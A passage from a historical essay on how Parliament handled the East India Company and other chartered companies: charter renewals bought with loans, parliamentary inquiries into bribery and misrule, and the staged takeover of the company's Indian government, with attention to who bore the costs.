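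The government's need for war funds decided the contest. In 1697 it spent £7.9 million and raised only £3.3 million in taxes. Bogart writes that the old company offered to lend £500,000 at 4 percent interest, while the *Abstract* puts its first formal offer, in the spring of 1698, at £700,000. A rival syndicate with friends in the Whig party, which then had a Commons majority, offered £2 million at 8 percent. In June the old company said it could also raise up to £2 million, but the bill favoring its rivals was already far advanced.

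Parliament chose the larger loan, although the interest would cost taxpayers £160,000 a year, compared with £20,000 on the old company's offer of £500,000. It gave the rivals exclusive rights of their own and let the old company trade until September 1701, which roughly honoured the three years' notice. Buyers benefited from the competition for a few years, until the two companies merged, but neither side had proposed to open the trade permanently.

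### A debt that protected the company

As the merger neared completion in 1709, Queen Anne's government demanded an interest-free loan of £1.2 million, which raised the state's debt to the united company to £3.2 million. In return, Parliament guaranteed the company's monopoly for at least eighteen years. After that, Parliament could end the monopoly by giving three years' notice and repaying the whole debt. The debt equalled about 61 percent of the government's revenue in 1710, so the loans protected the company against losing its privileges.

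The merchants who challenged the monopoly in 1730 therefore had to address the government's debt as well as argue for wider trade. They offered to provide the £3.2 million in five payments by 1735, at a lower interest rate. After the Commons rejected their offer, the old company paid £200,000, accepted a lower rate and kept its monopoly until at least 1769. The challenge saved taxpayers some money but gained nothing for the challengers or for people who bought Asian goods.

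In 1744 the company lent the government another £1 million, at 3 percent, during a war with France and Spain. Its monopoly now ran until at least 1780. From then on, ministers waited for each term to end before reconsidering the monopoly. Bogart attributes this change to calmer politics and better public finance. By the 1750s the government could borrow by selling 3 percent consols, bonds with no fixed repayment date, and it did not need an emergency loan from the company during the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. Parliament still imposed other burdens between renewals, such as annual payments of £400,000 from 1767.

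Lord North, the prime minister, tried to get more from the company when the next term ended. He asked for a loan of £2 million, then £1.4 million, and threatened to end the charter when the company refused. In 1781 he gave up the loan and settled for £400,000 and a share of high dividends. Britain was fighting France, and the company was paying for the army that defended India. In the next negotiations, Henry Dundas was open to free trade in exports but wanted the company to keep its import monopoly, because its cargoes were the best way to bring India's surplus revenue to Britain. The state could legally have ended the monopoly both times, but thought it needed the company too much to do so.

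### The cost of an insecure charter

A charter that the state can easily revoke has a serious disadvantage, because a company that expects to lose its privileges or to pay heavily for them has less reason to build ships and forts that take years to earn back their cost.

Bogart sets out the problem in a simple model of a king who can sell a rival entry to the company's trade. Suppose the rival would pay £80,000. If the king values the company's political support and his own reputation for keeping promises at £50,000, the company can keep him loyal by paying £30,000. A new minister without ties to the company may value neither, which would raise the price to £80,000. If the company could earn £100,000 by spending £40,000 on ships, it would make £30,000 after paying the lower price but lose £20,000 after paying the higher one, so it may not build the ships.

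He tested the idea against the company's shipping tonnage from 1601 to 1795. Tonnage grew significantly more slowly when a new Lord Chancellor took office, when Britain was at war in Europe or America, and when the company's fleet was large relative to the government's tax revenue. The same events had no significant effect on the VOC's tonnage, so a general problem in Asian trade probably doesn't explain the slower growth. Investors were worried too. The English company's share price peaked at 95 percent of the VOC's in the early 1680s but had fallen to 11 percent by 1697.

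The English share of European shipping to Asia fell from 25.5 percent in the 1630s to 15.6 percent in the 1730s, then rose to 33.9 percent in the 1780s. More secure privileges may have contributed to the recovery, but the conquest of Bengal did too. A smaller company fleet did not necessarily mean a loss to the public, since interlopers' ships could carry some of the goods instead.

The evidence is strongest against rulers who broke or resold their promises partway through a term. A fixed term that ministers honour causes less harm, because the company knows how long it has to recover its money. But the company still has the least reason to invest in the last few years, as William III worried.

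### From a privilege to a right

The expiry dates mattered only if the company accepted that its powers were delegated by the Crown. Srivastava finds that, in its records from 1678 to 1795, the company gradually stopped describing them that way and began to claim them as its own right. When the directors petitioned against the rival company in 1698, they spoke of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". By 1773, when they opposed Lord North's plans for closer supervision, they spoke only of rights, which they called "sacred".

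She also counted how often sovereign rights were on the agenda at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775. The number rose around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies, rose again after the grant of the diwani in 1765, and was highest in 1773. She argues that negotiating as a power among other powers taught the directors to see the company as a power. Her measure is rather broad, because the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty" and she relied on mentions of "rights", which any company will talk about when it fears for its property.

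The company's answer of 1692 also suggests that the change began earlier. In it, the company claimed its Indian forts, towns and territories "for ever", with as good a title as it had to its warehouses in England. It said they had cost more than £1 million and refused to give them up without payment. But it still traced this title to the king, as an English landowner might trace his manor to a royal grant. The claim of 1773 went further because it covered the power to govern, which the company no longer presented as depending entirely on the Crown or Parliament.

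If the company owned its powers, they would not return to the state when its charter ended. The company could demand compensation for them, and ministers who took them would seem to be stealing. The diwani made the claim of ownership more plausible because it came from the Mughal emperor. The expiry terms that Parliament set from 1709 applied to the trade monopoly. Letting the monopoly lapse would have opened the market to other merchants, but would not clearly have stopped the company from taxing Bengal.

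Parliament resolved in 1773 that the East India Company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The company replied that it would rather go without its rescue loan than accept such terms. Lord North got much of the supervision he wanted but did not settle who owned Bengal.

### The loss of the Indian monopoly in 1813

The company's chairmen tried to avoid a public contest over the next renewal. In a secret letter of October 1808, which appears in *Correspondence and proceedings in the negociation*, they told the minister Robert Dundas, Henry's son, that early renewal would benefit both the public and the company. The term had about five years left, and they had not yet formally asked their own board.

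Dundas, who became Lord Melville in 1811, was not persuaded that the monopoly should continue. He argued that it was unjust to Britain and to the people of British India if the company traded less efficiently than private merchants, and that a more efficient company would beat its competitors without a monopoly. Lord Buckinghamshire, who led the negotiations for the government, agreed with him.

Merchants and manufacturers outside London, led by Liverpool and Manchester, made the same demand much more forcefully than in the 1790s, sending Parliament 130 petitions. Manchester did not yet have its own member of Parliament, but ministers had other reasons to listen. Northern industry had grown quickly, Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods, and rising prices in 1812 made riots in the towns more likely.

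The Treasury also had less to lose if ministers opened the Indian trade. Most of the company's goods other than tea came from India, and customs duties on these non-tea goods fell from about £864,000 a year around 1799 to £135,000 around 1810. Over the same period the government's total revenue more than doubled, to £66.8 million, partly because of the new income tax.

In May 1812 a merchant with a grievance against the government shot and killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval. The company had many allies among Perceval's supporters, but far fewer in the coalition that governed after the October election. One director admitted, "I had no idea we stood on such weak ground". Between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813, the company's share price fell nearly 6.4 percent relative to the Bank of England's.

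Bogart treats Perceval's assassination as one of several causes, and it was probably not the most important. Melville had argued for competition in 1811, while Perceval was still alive, and Indian customs had begun to fall before that. Perceval's death mainly made it harder for the company to resist. The fall in the share price does not isolate the effect of his death, since investors were also reacting to the election and the petitions.

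The act of July 1813 opened trade with India to private British merchants. It also asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's Indian territories, although the company went on governing them. The state had finally used the charter's expiry to let outsiders in instead of selling the monopoly back to the company. British exporters gained the most. Indian weavers soon faced much more competition from Lancashire cotton.

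### Why tea took another twenty years

The same act let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China. The duty on tea brought in almost £3 million a year around 1810, during an expensive war, and was easiest to collect from a single importer. The Treasury's interest therefore helped to open the Indian trade and to keep the China trade closed.

Parliament ended the China monopoly in 1833, when the company's term was about to run out. The campaigners were stronger by then, because the Reform Act of 1832 had given Manchester and other industrial towns their own seats, and the Commons inquiry of 1830 had collected evidence about the price of tea. The company gave up all trade but continued to govern India. The merchants who campaigned against the monopoly wanted the business for themselves, but many households also gained when tea prices fell. This was the clearest benefit that ordinary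 British households received from the end of a charter term.

The charter's fixed term had forced Parliament to decide on renewal, but it had also given ministers a reason to wait until it expired. A family that thought it was paying too much for tea in 1814 could not expect legal competition in the trade until the 1830s.

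## Parliamentary inquiries and company influence over Parliament

Parliament could use a charter's expiry to protect the public only if its members found out what the company had been doing. They also had to be willing to act on what they found, even though some of them owned the company's stock or had made their fortunes in its service.

A Commons committee could demand a company's books and summon its directors, and the House could imprison anyone who refused to answer. It could not normally examine witnesses on oath.

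### The company's books in 1695

The inquiry of 1695 began in January, when the people of Royston complained to the Commons that troops were extorting money from them. *The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons* (1742) recounts that members traced the problem partly to army agents who had held back the soldiers' pay, and then found bribery elsewhere. In March they appointed a committee to inspect the books of the East India Company, which had obtained a new charter from William III two years earlier.

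The committee found that the company had paid out £87,402 in 1693 for "special service" and the charter. Sir Thomas Cooke, its governor, had told his fellow directors how much he was spending but not who received it. Similar payments since 1688 brought the total to £103,165. Cooke had also taken £90,000, supposedly to buy stock for the company, but its books showed no more than £18,300 of such stock. He told a colleague that this money was to reward people if a bill passed. The company had also agreed to pay £12,000 for saltpetre that cost £2,000 to buy. Bogart reports an allegation that the company spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and Parliament. The special payments, the £90,000 and the excess price of the saltpetre add up to about that much, but the committee never showed that most of it reached a minister or a member.

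Five members of the Commons, including Cooke, had been at the meetings that approved the payments, and the committee "did not think fit to examine them". When Cooke refused to explain where the money had gone, the House sent him to the Tower. *Sir Thomas Cooke's Indemnity Act 1694*, which dates from April 1695 despite its title, required him to stay there until he gave a full account on oath.

Cooke then said he believed that £10,000 had gone to the king as a customary present. Cooke had given £40,000 to a merchant, Sir Basil Firebrace, who at first claimed to have kept nearly all of it. Firebrace also said he had promised 5,500 guineas to a go-between to win over the Duke of Leeds, the president of the king's council. The Commons impeached Leeds, meaning they would prosecute him before the Lords. On 29 April the Commons empowered the committee in charge of the case to send for people and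 papers, but the servant who had collected the money soon disappeared. The king ended the session on 3 May, and Leeds never stood trial.

During the debates, one member asked, "By what Law is it a Crime to take Money at Court?" Another answered that if there was no such law, it was time to make one. The day before the session ended, the House declared that offering money to a member was a high crime, but the company kept its charter.

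### A share of Bengal's revenue

Money also prompted the next major inquiry. Early in 1766, news reached London that Bengal might yield £2 million a year after expenses. The price of East India stock rose from 165 in April to 210 in September. The shareholders raised their dividend from 6 to 10 percent, even though ministers had already warned that Parliament would look into the company's affairs. Thomas (2002), in *George III*, calls the increase "foolishly provocative".

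William Pitt the Elder, who now led the government as Earl of Chatham, wanted Parliament to declare that the Indian territory belonged to the Crown. Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019) quotes him complaining that the company's "plunderers" were sending Asian wealth to nabobs, a name for men who came home rich from India, instead of to the government's Exchequer.

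The Commons voted for an inquiry by 129 to 76 in November 1766. The cabinet disagreed about who owned Bengal, so ministers at first asked only for papers, not witnesses. Charles Townshend, the chancellor of the exchequer, thought the company had a right to its territory and kept postponing the committee while he negotiated with the directors. He had also been speculating in East India stock. The committee eventually heard from civil and military officers who had served in India, and their evidence survives in the British Library's *Manuscript minutes, dated 27 Mar-13 Apr 1767*.

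The government settled for £400,000 a year and left the question of ownership open. The inquiry gave members a better idea of what Bengal was worth but did little to control how the company governed there. Bowen (2009) argues in *Crown and Company (I)* that nobody had defined the Indian problem clearly, and that ministers and the company pursued different priorities until 1772, by which time Bengal had been through the famine.

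### Clive before the Commons

In April 1772 John Burgoyne, an army officer and member of Parliament, persuaded the Commons to appoint a Select Committee on the East India Company. Newspapers had been reporting the famine in Bengal and the fortunes company men had made there. That autumn the company ran out of money, and the Commons chose a separate Committee of Secrecy to go through its accounts.

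Burgoyne's committee produced five reports. According to the catalogue entry for the British Library's *Nature, State, and Condition of the East India Company*, they covered the company's charters, its agreements with employees, its conquests, its disputes with foreign companies and its management in London. The members admitted in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* that they could not examine everything the House had asked them to, but they traced more than £2 million in presents that company men had received from Indian rulers and others in Bengal between 1757 and 1766. Robert Clive had taken £234,000 after his victory at Plassey. Clive, who sat in the Commons, complained that the committee had treated him like a sheep-stealer.

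In May 1773 Burgoyne won a vote that all territory acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown. When he then turned to Clive, the Commons recorded that Clive had obtained the £234,000, but struck out the words accusing him of abusing his power and added that he had done his country "great and meritorious services". Srivastava's statement that Clive was cleared of all charges is true only in the sense that he escaped condemnation. Clive kept his fortune, and the people of Bengal did not get the presents back. Parliament passed an act to regulate the company that year.

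### Fox's India Bill

Two more committees began work in 1781, when the company was at war in southern India and its government in Bengal was in dispute with the Supreme Court. Edmund Burke dominated one of them, the Select Committee. The House of Commons had told it to consider both how Britain could hold India to its own advantage and how to promote "the happiness of the native inhabitants". Its ninth report, in June 1783, blamed the company's mismanagement on the lack of regular public inquiry.

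By then Parliament had tried to act on what it had learned. In 1782 it called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. Srivastava found that the directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because Hastings was doing better in the war against the Marathas. Members of Parliament knew what he had done but still depended on the company to dismiss him.

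Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with Lord North, proposed to end this dependence. His India Bill of November 1783 would have put seven commissioners in charge of the company for four years, with control of its government in India and its appointments. The directors protested that the commissioners would seize the company's property and run its trade while the company bore the risk.

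Burke had defended the company's chartered rights in 1767, but he later argued that a charter giving some people power over others was very different from Magna Carta, which limited power. He considered such authority a trust, held for the benefit of the people under it. Because Parliament had granted this trust, he argued, it was responsible for taking it back when the company abused it.

Opponents of the bill also had a good argument, because all seven commissioners supported Fox or North, and a ministry that controlled thousands of well-paid Indian posts might be very hard to remove. The bill would have transferred control of the government of India from the company's shareholders to a political party.

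The Commons passed the bill by 208 votes to 102. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, describes how the company's friends helped to stop it in the Lords. John Robinson had once managed the company's directors for North but had since deserted him for William Pitt the Younger. Robinson, the City merchant Richard Atkinson and an agent of the king canvassed the Lords and concluded that they would reject the bill if George III made his dislike of it clear. The king let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. They defeated it in December by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the government and made Pitt prime minister.

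The company had therefore lost by two to one in the elected house and won with the help of a king who wanted to be rid of Fox. The company still had enough influence to make Pitt careful. He consulted the directors about his own bill, left them their appointments in India, and told the Commons that he was acting "by consent and not by violence". Fox's supporters defeated the bill by 222 to 214 in January 1784, but Pitt won a large majority in that spring's election.

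Philips counts 60 men with East India interests who won seats in 1784, including a few who entered Parliament that summer. At least 36 supported Pitt and 14 supported Fox. The company's directors expected Pitt to be grateful, but they did not get everything they wanted. When they objected to a clause that let a government board, created by Pitt's act of 1784, "direct" their political business, Pitt's adviser Henry Dundas marked the objection "Inadmissible".

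Even after so many inquiries, Parliament did not have reliable accounts. The directors told Pitt in 1784 that the company had a cash balance of £1,310,000. A Commons committee criticised their estimates as exaggerated but took a favourable view of the company's finances, and Pitt accepted that view. According to Philips, Pitt knew that no complete and accurate accounts had arrived from India since 1781.

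### Counting the company's members

Bogart gives these figures for the members of the Commons connected to the company:

| Date | Company members | Share of the House | With the government | With the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1784 | 57 | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| August 1790 | 69 | 12% | 51% | 36% |
| May 1796 | 69 | 12% | 48% | 38% |
| August 1802 | 93 | 14% | 40% | 32% |
| April 1805 | 101 | 15% | 37% | 34% |
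| December 1806 | 83 | 13% | 40% | 22% |
| June 1807 | 84 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| April 1812 | 89 | 14% | 57% | 38% |
| June 1813 | 87 | 13% | 28% | 31% |
| August 1818 | 62 | 9% | 66% | 21% |

The last two columns are shares of the company's members. The House grew from 558 seats to 658 in 1801, when Irish members joined.

Bogart took the names from Philips, who had compiled them from parliamentary lists and company records. Philips divided them into two main groups. The City and Shipping interest was London merchants and shipowners who did business with the company, and the Indian interest was mostly men who had worked or made money in India. A man could be listed because of his career even if he hadn't voted as the directors wished.

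Popular histories often say that a quarter or more of the members were tied to the company. They usually get the higher figure by counting everyone who owned its stock. This reasonably measures who had money at stake, but it includes people with a small investment and no other connection. Stock ownership is also a poor guide to how members voted. In 1721, a House full of South Sea investors confiscated the estates of the South Sea Company's directors.

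The company's members rarely acted as one party. In 1805, the year in the table with the most company members, about as many supported the opposition as the government. The company was helped most by members who supported the government. In 1790, 35 of its members supported Pitt, and Bogart thinks they could have made it significantly harder for him to govern by turning against him. Between April 1812 and June 1813, the number of company members who supported the government fell from about 51 to about 24, though the total fell by only two. The company lost its Indian monopoly that summer.

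Bogart finds the same pattern in the 1690s. He searched members' biographies for speeches, motions and other actions for or against the company. From 1690 to 1695, when the Tories had a small majority, they took 59 percent of the actions for the company and 24 percent of those against it. The company's position weakened after the Whigs took control. A company with friends in only one party could lose its protection at an election, so the public had some help even when members were not disinterested.

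### The impeachment of Warren Hastings

Hastings returned to England in 1785, and Burke sought to have him impeached. In April and May 1786, Burke presented the *Articles of Charge of High Crimes and Misdemeanors against Warren Hastings*, which accused Hastings of driving out the raja of Benares with demands for money, helping the ruler of Oudh to seize the treasure of his own mother and grandmother, taking presents, and giving wasteful contracts to his favourites.

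Hastings's impeachment was the closest Parliament came to a great inquiry into harm to Indians, but other motives also contributed to it. Philip Francis, who supplied Burke with much of his information, had been Hastings's rival on the council in Bengal and had fought a duel with him. The Commons rejected the first charge, about a war against the Rohillas of northern India. The case survived because Pitt unexpectedly supported the charge about Benares, and historians still disagree about why he did.

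Hastings's trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788. Burke attacked what he called "geographical morality", the idea that an Englishman's duties changed when he reached Asia. He said Hastings could not claim arbitrary power from the company, because neither the company nor Parliament had any to give. He wanted the Lords to hear the people of India as if they were British.

Hastings answered that he had saved the company's territory during a dangerous war, with little money and a hostile council. He said he had spent the presents on the company's business, and that the raja of Benares owed it help as a subject. The Lords applied the ordinary rules of evidence, which made it hard to prove events from several years earlier and thousands of miles away. They heard the case on fewer than 150 days in seven years. Britain went to war with France during the trial, and many people lost interest.

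In April 1795, 29 peers voted on the verdict and acquitted Hastings on every charge. No more than six found him guilty on any one charge. His defence had cost about £70,000. The company gave him a pension of £4,000 a year and lent him £50,000 without interest. The trial had caused him years of worry and used up most of his money, which may have made other officials more careful. But it was a very slow way to control a governor, and it began after he had gone home.

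### Fur traders and raiders

The Hudson's Bay Company faced its first big parliamentary inquiry in 1749. Merchants who wanted to enter the trade had pushed for it, as had Arthur Dobbs, an Irish politician who accused the company of neglecting the search for a north-west passage to Asia. A Commons committee questioned former employees and obtained the company's trade figures. It heard that the company had only a few posts on the coast and had done little to explore inland. But the government's lawyers had already advised that the charter was valid, and the Commons left the monopoly alone.

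A second committee investigated the company in 1857. The company's licence to trade in the far west would expire in two years, and politicians in Canada wanted its land. Edward Ellice, a leading figure in the company, sat on the committee and also gave evidence to it. Sir George Simpson, who governed the territory, said that very little of it was suitable for farming. Other committee members embarrassed him by quoting his own book, which praised the fertile country along the Rainy River.

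The committee recommended letting Canada take over the best farmland and letting the company keep its monopoly elsewhere, partly because competing traders might bring more alcohol to Indigenous communities. It also printed a letter from Peguis, a Saulteaux chief, who said his people had never sold their land to the company. His complaint had little effect on the transfer to Canada twelve years later.

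The inquiry into the British South Africa Company began after the Jameson Raid. In the last days of 1895, Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, led about 500 men into the Transvaal, an independent republic, hoping to help an uprising there. They surrendered within a week. The raid embarrassed Britain in front of its European rivals, and the Commons appointed a committee to investigate it and the company's administration.

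Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, sat on the committee even though one of its tasks was to find out whether he had known about the plan. Cecil Rhodes, who had founded the company, refused to hand over telegrams that might have answered the question, and the committee did not force him to. In July 1897 the committee condemned Rhodes and cleared Chamberlain. Rhodes had resigned from the company's board but returned to it in 1898. Jameson went to prison for a few months after a criminal trial and later became prime minister of the Cape Colony.

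The committee reported only on the raid and did not examine how the company ruled Africans. A British official, Sir Richard Martin, had investigated this separately after the uprising of 1896 and found that the company's officers were forcing Africans to work. Parliament had opened an inquiry within a year or so of the raid, which was an attack on a white-run republic, but had not done so after the conquest of the Ndebele in 1893.

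### Printed evidence and unpunished men

The inquiries largely failed to punish people. Leeds escaped trial, Clive was thanked as well as rebuked, the Lords acquitted Hastings, and Rhodes regained his seat on the board. Most inquiries began because the company had money that ministers wanted or needed money itself, because it was at war, or because its officials had come home suspiciously rich. Rival merchants and expiring charters prompted most of the rest. Members often discussed the suffering of Indians, but it seldom led to an inquiry unless one of these other causes was also present.

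Parliamentary committees should not be judged only by whether they led to punishment, because they also made it much harder for companies to keep their business secret. In 1773 anyone in London could buy the House of Commons' *The genuine minutes of the select committee* or the Committee of Secrecy's report on the East India Company's accounts at T. Evans's shop in Paternoster Row. Parliament drew on such evidence when it passed the acts of 1773 and 1784. Burke could hardly have prepared his charges against Hastings without the work of the committees of the early 1780s.

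Published evidence had the most effect when the state also had leverage over the company. In 1695 the Commons learned much about the East India Company's payments, but the king could end the session and the charter stayed in force. In 1749 a committee published figures that the Hudson's Bay Company would have preferred to keep private, but nothing changed. In 1773, by contrast, the East India Company needed a loan, so Parliament could set conditions for lending the money.

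An expiring charter gave Parliament a similar opportunity if the inquiry started early enough. In 1813 the whole House of Commons heard witnesses on the Indian trade, which delayed its other business. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, includes a complaint that after about a fortnight members had not heard half of the company's witnesses. *HC Deb 09 February 1830* shows that ministers began earlier the next time, asking for a committee to investigate before they proposed any plan for the charter. That left three years to argue about the committee's evidence on tea prices before Parliament ended the China monopoly.

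Parliament's inquiries therefore gave British people some protection, but it came late and depended on ministers having a reason and an opportunity to act. People in Bengal got even less protection. The committees of 1772 and 1773 gathered their evidence too late to help those who died in the famine, and the survivors received no compensation.

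## Government supervision, takeover and who paid for them

By 1773 ministers knew a lot about the East India Company, and its need for a loan gave them power over it. But they could take control only if Britain could govern India without the company, or at least make the company obey. They took control in five steps over about a century.

| Step | Years after Plassey (1757) | Years after the diwani (1765) | What the company could still do |
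|---|---|---|---|
| Loan and Regulating Act, 1773 | 16 | 8 | Trade, appoint officials and write its own orders to India |
| Board of Control, 1784 | 27 | 19 | Trade, appoint officials and draft orders that ministers could rewrite |
| End of trading, 1833 | 76 | 68 | Appoint officials and draft orders |
| Transfer to the Crown, 1858 | 101 | 93 | Pay out a dividend |
| Dissolution, 1874, under an act of 1873 | 117 | 109 | Nothing |

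### A loan with conditions

Parliament lent the company £1.4 million in 1773 and let it suspend its payments of £400,000 a year to the Treasury. Until it repaid the loan, which took most of the decade, it could pay shareholders no more than 6 percent a year, down from 12.5 percent two years earlier. The rescue therefore cost shareholders some of their dividends and British taxpayers the suspended payments.

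The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal and gave them some authority over Madras and Bombay. The five decided by majority vote, and three of the councillors regularly outvoted Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, until one of them died in 1776. The act banned presents from Indians and stopped the most senior officials and the tax collectors from trading for themselves. In London, directors now served for four years instead of one, so they had less need to please shareholders who wanted posts in India for their relatives.

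The directors also had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, war and government. This kept ministers informed but did not put them in charge, because the directors still wrote the replies. When the Commons wanted Hastings dismissed in 1782, it could only ask the company to dismiss him.

### Ministers who could rewrite the orders

Pitt's act of 1784 filled this gap by creating the Board of Control, which had up to six privy councillors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer. The directors still drafted orders to India, but they had to submit any draft about government, war or revenue to the Board. The Board could rewrite these drafts, and the directors then had to send the altered versions under their own names. It could also send secret orders about war and diplomacy through a committee of three directors, who could not show them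 to the other twenty-one. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments, though the Crown could recall anyone they appointed.

In 1787 ministers decided to send four more regiments of the king's army to India and charge the cost to the company. The directors replied that they had not asked for the troops and did not have to pay for them. Pitt got Parliament to pass an act in 1788 confirming that the Board could take the cost from Indian revenues. Ministers had shown that they could make the company obey, and they had used this power to make Indian taxpayers pay for the troops.

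The act of 1784 also condemned schemes of conquest in India as contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, but the company's army kept growing under the Board's supervision. In 1838 the Board's president, John Hobhouse, supported an invasion of Afghanistan that ended in disaster. Most of the company's directors had no say in the invasion, and India paid for most of it.

Supervision made officials more honest. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised their salaries and enforced the ban on private trade much more strictly. Bengali merchants therefore had less to fear from officials who used their positions to force goods on them. Cornwallis also kept Indians out of senior posts.

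### The end of trading, and then of company rule

The company lost its last monopoly in 1833 and had to stop trading. Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* left it in charge of British India until 30 April 1854. Charles Grant, the president of the Board of Control, explained why the company should stop trading in a speech reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 13 June 1833 vol 18 cc698-785*. He thought that Indians could not trust rulers who were also merchants, and that the company had watched its spending in India too loosely because it relied on trade to pay its dividends. Grant admitted that taxes were too heavy and justice too slow, but claimed that company rule had greatly benefited Indians over the previous forty years. He was not a neutral judge, because his own department had supervised the company throughout that time.

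When the twenty years ran out, Parliament let the company continue without a fixed term. In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior company official, drafted its petition against losing its powers. He rightly argued that ministers had had the final say over Indian policy for decades and shared the blame for any failure, but the company lost its powers anyway.

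Parliament's *Act for the better Government of India* became law on 2 August 1858, less than fifteen months after the rebellion began. A secretary of state, advised by a Council of India, took over the powers of the directors and the Board. The directors chose seven of the council's fifteen original members from among current and former directors. Most members had to have spent at least ten years in India. The company's London staff went to work for the secretary of state, and its soldiers entered the queen's service on the same pay and terms.

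Many of the company's European soldiers objected to being moved into a new army without their consent. They wanted a bounty for joining or the right to leave, and in 1859 some refused to obey orders. The government let about 10,000 go home but did not give Indian soldiers a similar choice.

### Why it took a century

Distance slowed every attempt at control, but it does not explain why Britain left India to a company. Ceylon was just as far away, and Britain made it a Crown colony in 1802.

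War with France better explains part of the delay. Britain and France were at war for most of the period from 1778 to 1815, and ministers did not want to disrupt the army that defended India. But company rule lasted for forty-three years after Waterloo.

The British state also had no staff who could collect taxes in Bengal or command Indian troops. The Dutch had faced the same difficulty in 1674, when their West India Company went bankrupt. The Dutch state was unwilling and unable to govern and defend the company's colonies itself, so it chartered a second company and gave it the first one's assets.

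In 1858 Britain solved the problem of staffing by keeping the company's officials. It could probably have done the same in 1784, since the officials would have needed salaries whoever employed them. But the politicians of the 1780s could not agree on who should appoint them. Fox's India Bill failed partly because it would have given thousands of posts to his supporters. Grant was still using a version of this argument in 1833, when he said that the company protected India from the swings of British party politics.

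Britain's ability to replace the company therefore depended as much on domestic politics as on skill or soldiers. Ministers had less reason to take responsibility for India while the company obeyed them and revenue from its territory covered the cost of governing it. The rebellion made keeping the company in charge look more dangerous than replacing it.

### A dividend from Indian taxes

In 1833 the company agreed to give up its trade and property in return for a guaranteed income for its shareholders. They would receive £630,000 a year, the same as before, which was 10.5 percent of the company's £6 million of stock. After forty years Parliament could end this income by paying them £100 for every £5 5s. they received annually, a total of £12 million, or twice the face value of the stock.

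Robert Peel, the leader of the Conservative opposition, interrupted Grant's speech to ask whether Britain would be answerable for the money. Grant replied that the payments would be "totally independent of the finances of this country" and would come from India's revenue.

Grant thought this was fair to Indians because their government would receive the company's commercial property, which the company valued at £19 million. He admitted that the accounts were too complicated to check without a long dispute, which he said was why he had agreed to a compromise.

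The weekly magazine The Spectator attacked the settlement on 22 June 1833. It worked from an earlier valuation of £21 million and objected to several items:

- The company had valued its unsold tea at twice the price in Hamburg or Rotterdam, which added at least £2 million.
- It had overvalued its London buildings by about £1 million.
- It had counted £4.6 million that its Indian government supposedly owed to its trading side.
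- It had not deducted £3.8 million that it owed to holders of its bonds.

Without these items, the property was worth about £9.6 million, so India would have received substantial assets, but worth less than the £12 million it might have to pay to end the dividend. It also had to pay pensions to the company's commercial staff, which The Spectator put at about £250,000 a year at first.

The Spectator was a hostile source, but the stock price also suggests that the shareholders did well. The stock rose from £208 to £223 within half an hour when the government published its plan in March, a gain of £900,000 for the shareholders. By June it had reached £249, which brought their gain to almost £2.5 million. The magazine argued that a dividend of 8 percent would have been fair and would have saved India £150,000 a year. It also objected that nobody had asked Indians for their consent.

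The settlement ended the old argument about whether British tea drinkers or Indian taxpayers were paying the company's dividends, because once the company had stopped trading, the money had to come from India.

Part of the company's property went into a fund to guarantee the payments. The fund was to start at £2 million and grow with interest towards £12 million. The Spectator reported the £2 million figure, which it said the government had raised from £1.2 million, while Hansard records Grant as giving the fund's size as £12 million. To reach £12 million in forty years, the fund would have had to earn about 4.6 percent a year, more than British government bonds usually paid.

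### India's debts after 1858

The act of 1858 charged the dividend and all of the company's debts to "the Revenues of India alone". Indian taxpayers also had to pay for suppressing the rebellion, for the new minister's salary and for his council, whose members each received £1,200 a year, or £18,000 in total. British taxpayers, by contrast, paid the minister responsible for the other colonies.

The act did give Indian taxpayers some protection. The government could spend Indian revenue only on governing India, so ministers could no longer demand a yearly payment for the British Treasury, as they had in 1767. Except in an emergency, they also needed the consent of both houses of Parliament to spend Indian revenue on military operations beyond India's borders. But Indians had no seats in either house, and when Britain sent Indian troops to Abyssinia in 1867, Parliament agreed that India should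 keep paying their ordinary wages.

By March 1880 India's public debt was about £151 million, according to *The constitution and powers of the Government of India*. About £37 million of it had paid for public works expected to earn back their cost, and the other £114 million came from wars and famines. Not all of this dated from company rule, but the Crown had made India responsible for the company's wars as well as its own.

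The forty years of guaranteed dividends ended in 1874. The Duke of Argyll, the secretary of state for India, called the company "the shadow of a shade" when he asked the Lords to dissolve it (Hansard, *HL Deb 29 April 1873 vol 215 cc1114-6*). The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* let shareholders exchange their stock for other securities that the Indian government offered. Those who refused got £200 in cash for every £100 of stock. The company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874.

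Argyll said that paying off the shareholders would save India £450,000 a year. The dividend cost £630,000, so he evidently expected India to keep paying about £180,000 in interest on money borrowed to pay them off. At 4 percent, that was the interest on £4.5 million, which suggests that the guarantee fund had grown to only about £7.5 million. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 March 1873 vol 215 cc217-8* records that on the day the Commons resolved to redeem the dividend, it also agreed to a bill allowing the Indian government to borrow up to £8 million in Britain. The borrowing resolution did not mention the shareholders, but the limit was high enough to cover the fund's shortfall.

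Someone who held £100 of stock throughout would have received £420 in dividends and then £200 for the stock. Shareholders as a whole received £37.2 million from the dividends and the final payment combined. Even an investor who paid £208 the day before the government announced its plan earned about 5 percent a year for forty years and then got nearly all the money back.

Ministers could charge these costs to India instead of to British taxpayers. This protected British nationals, but only because the company had conquered a country that had a large revenue and whose people had no vote.

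### Dutch taxpayers had no India

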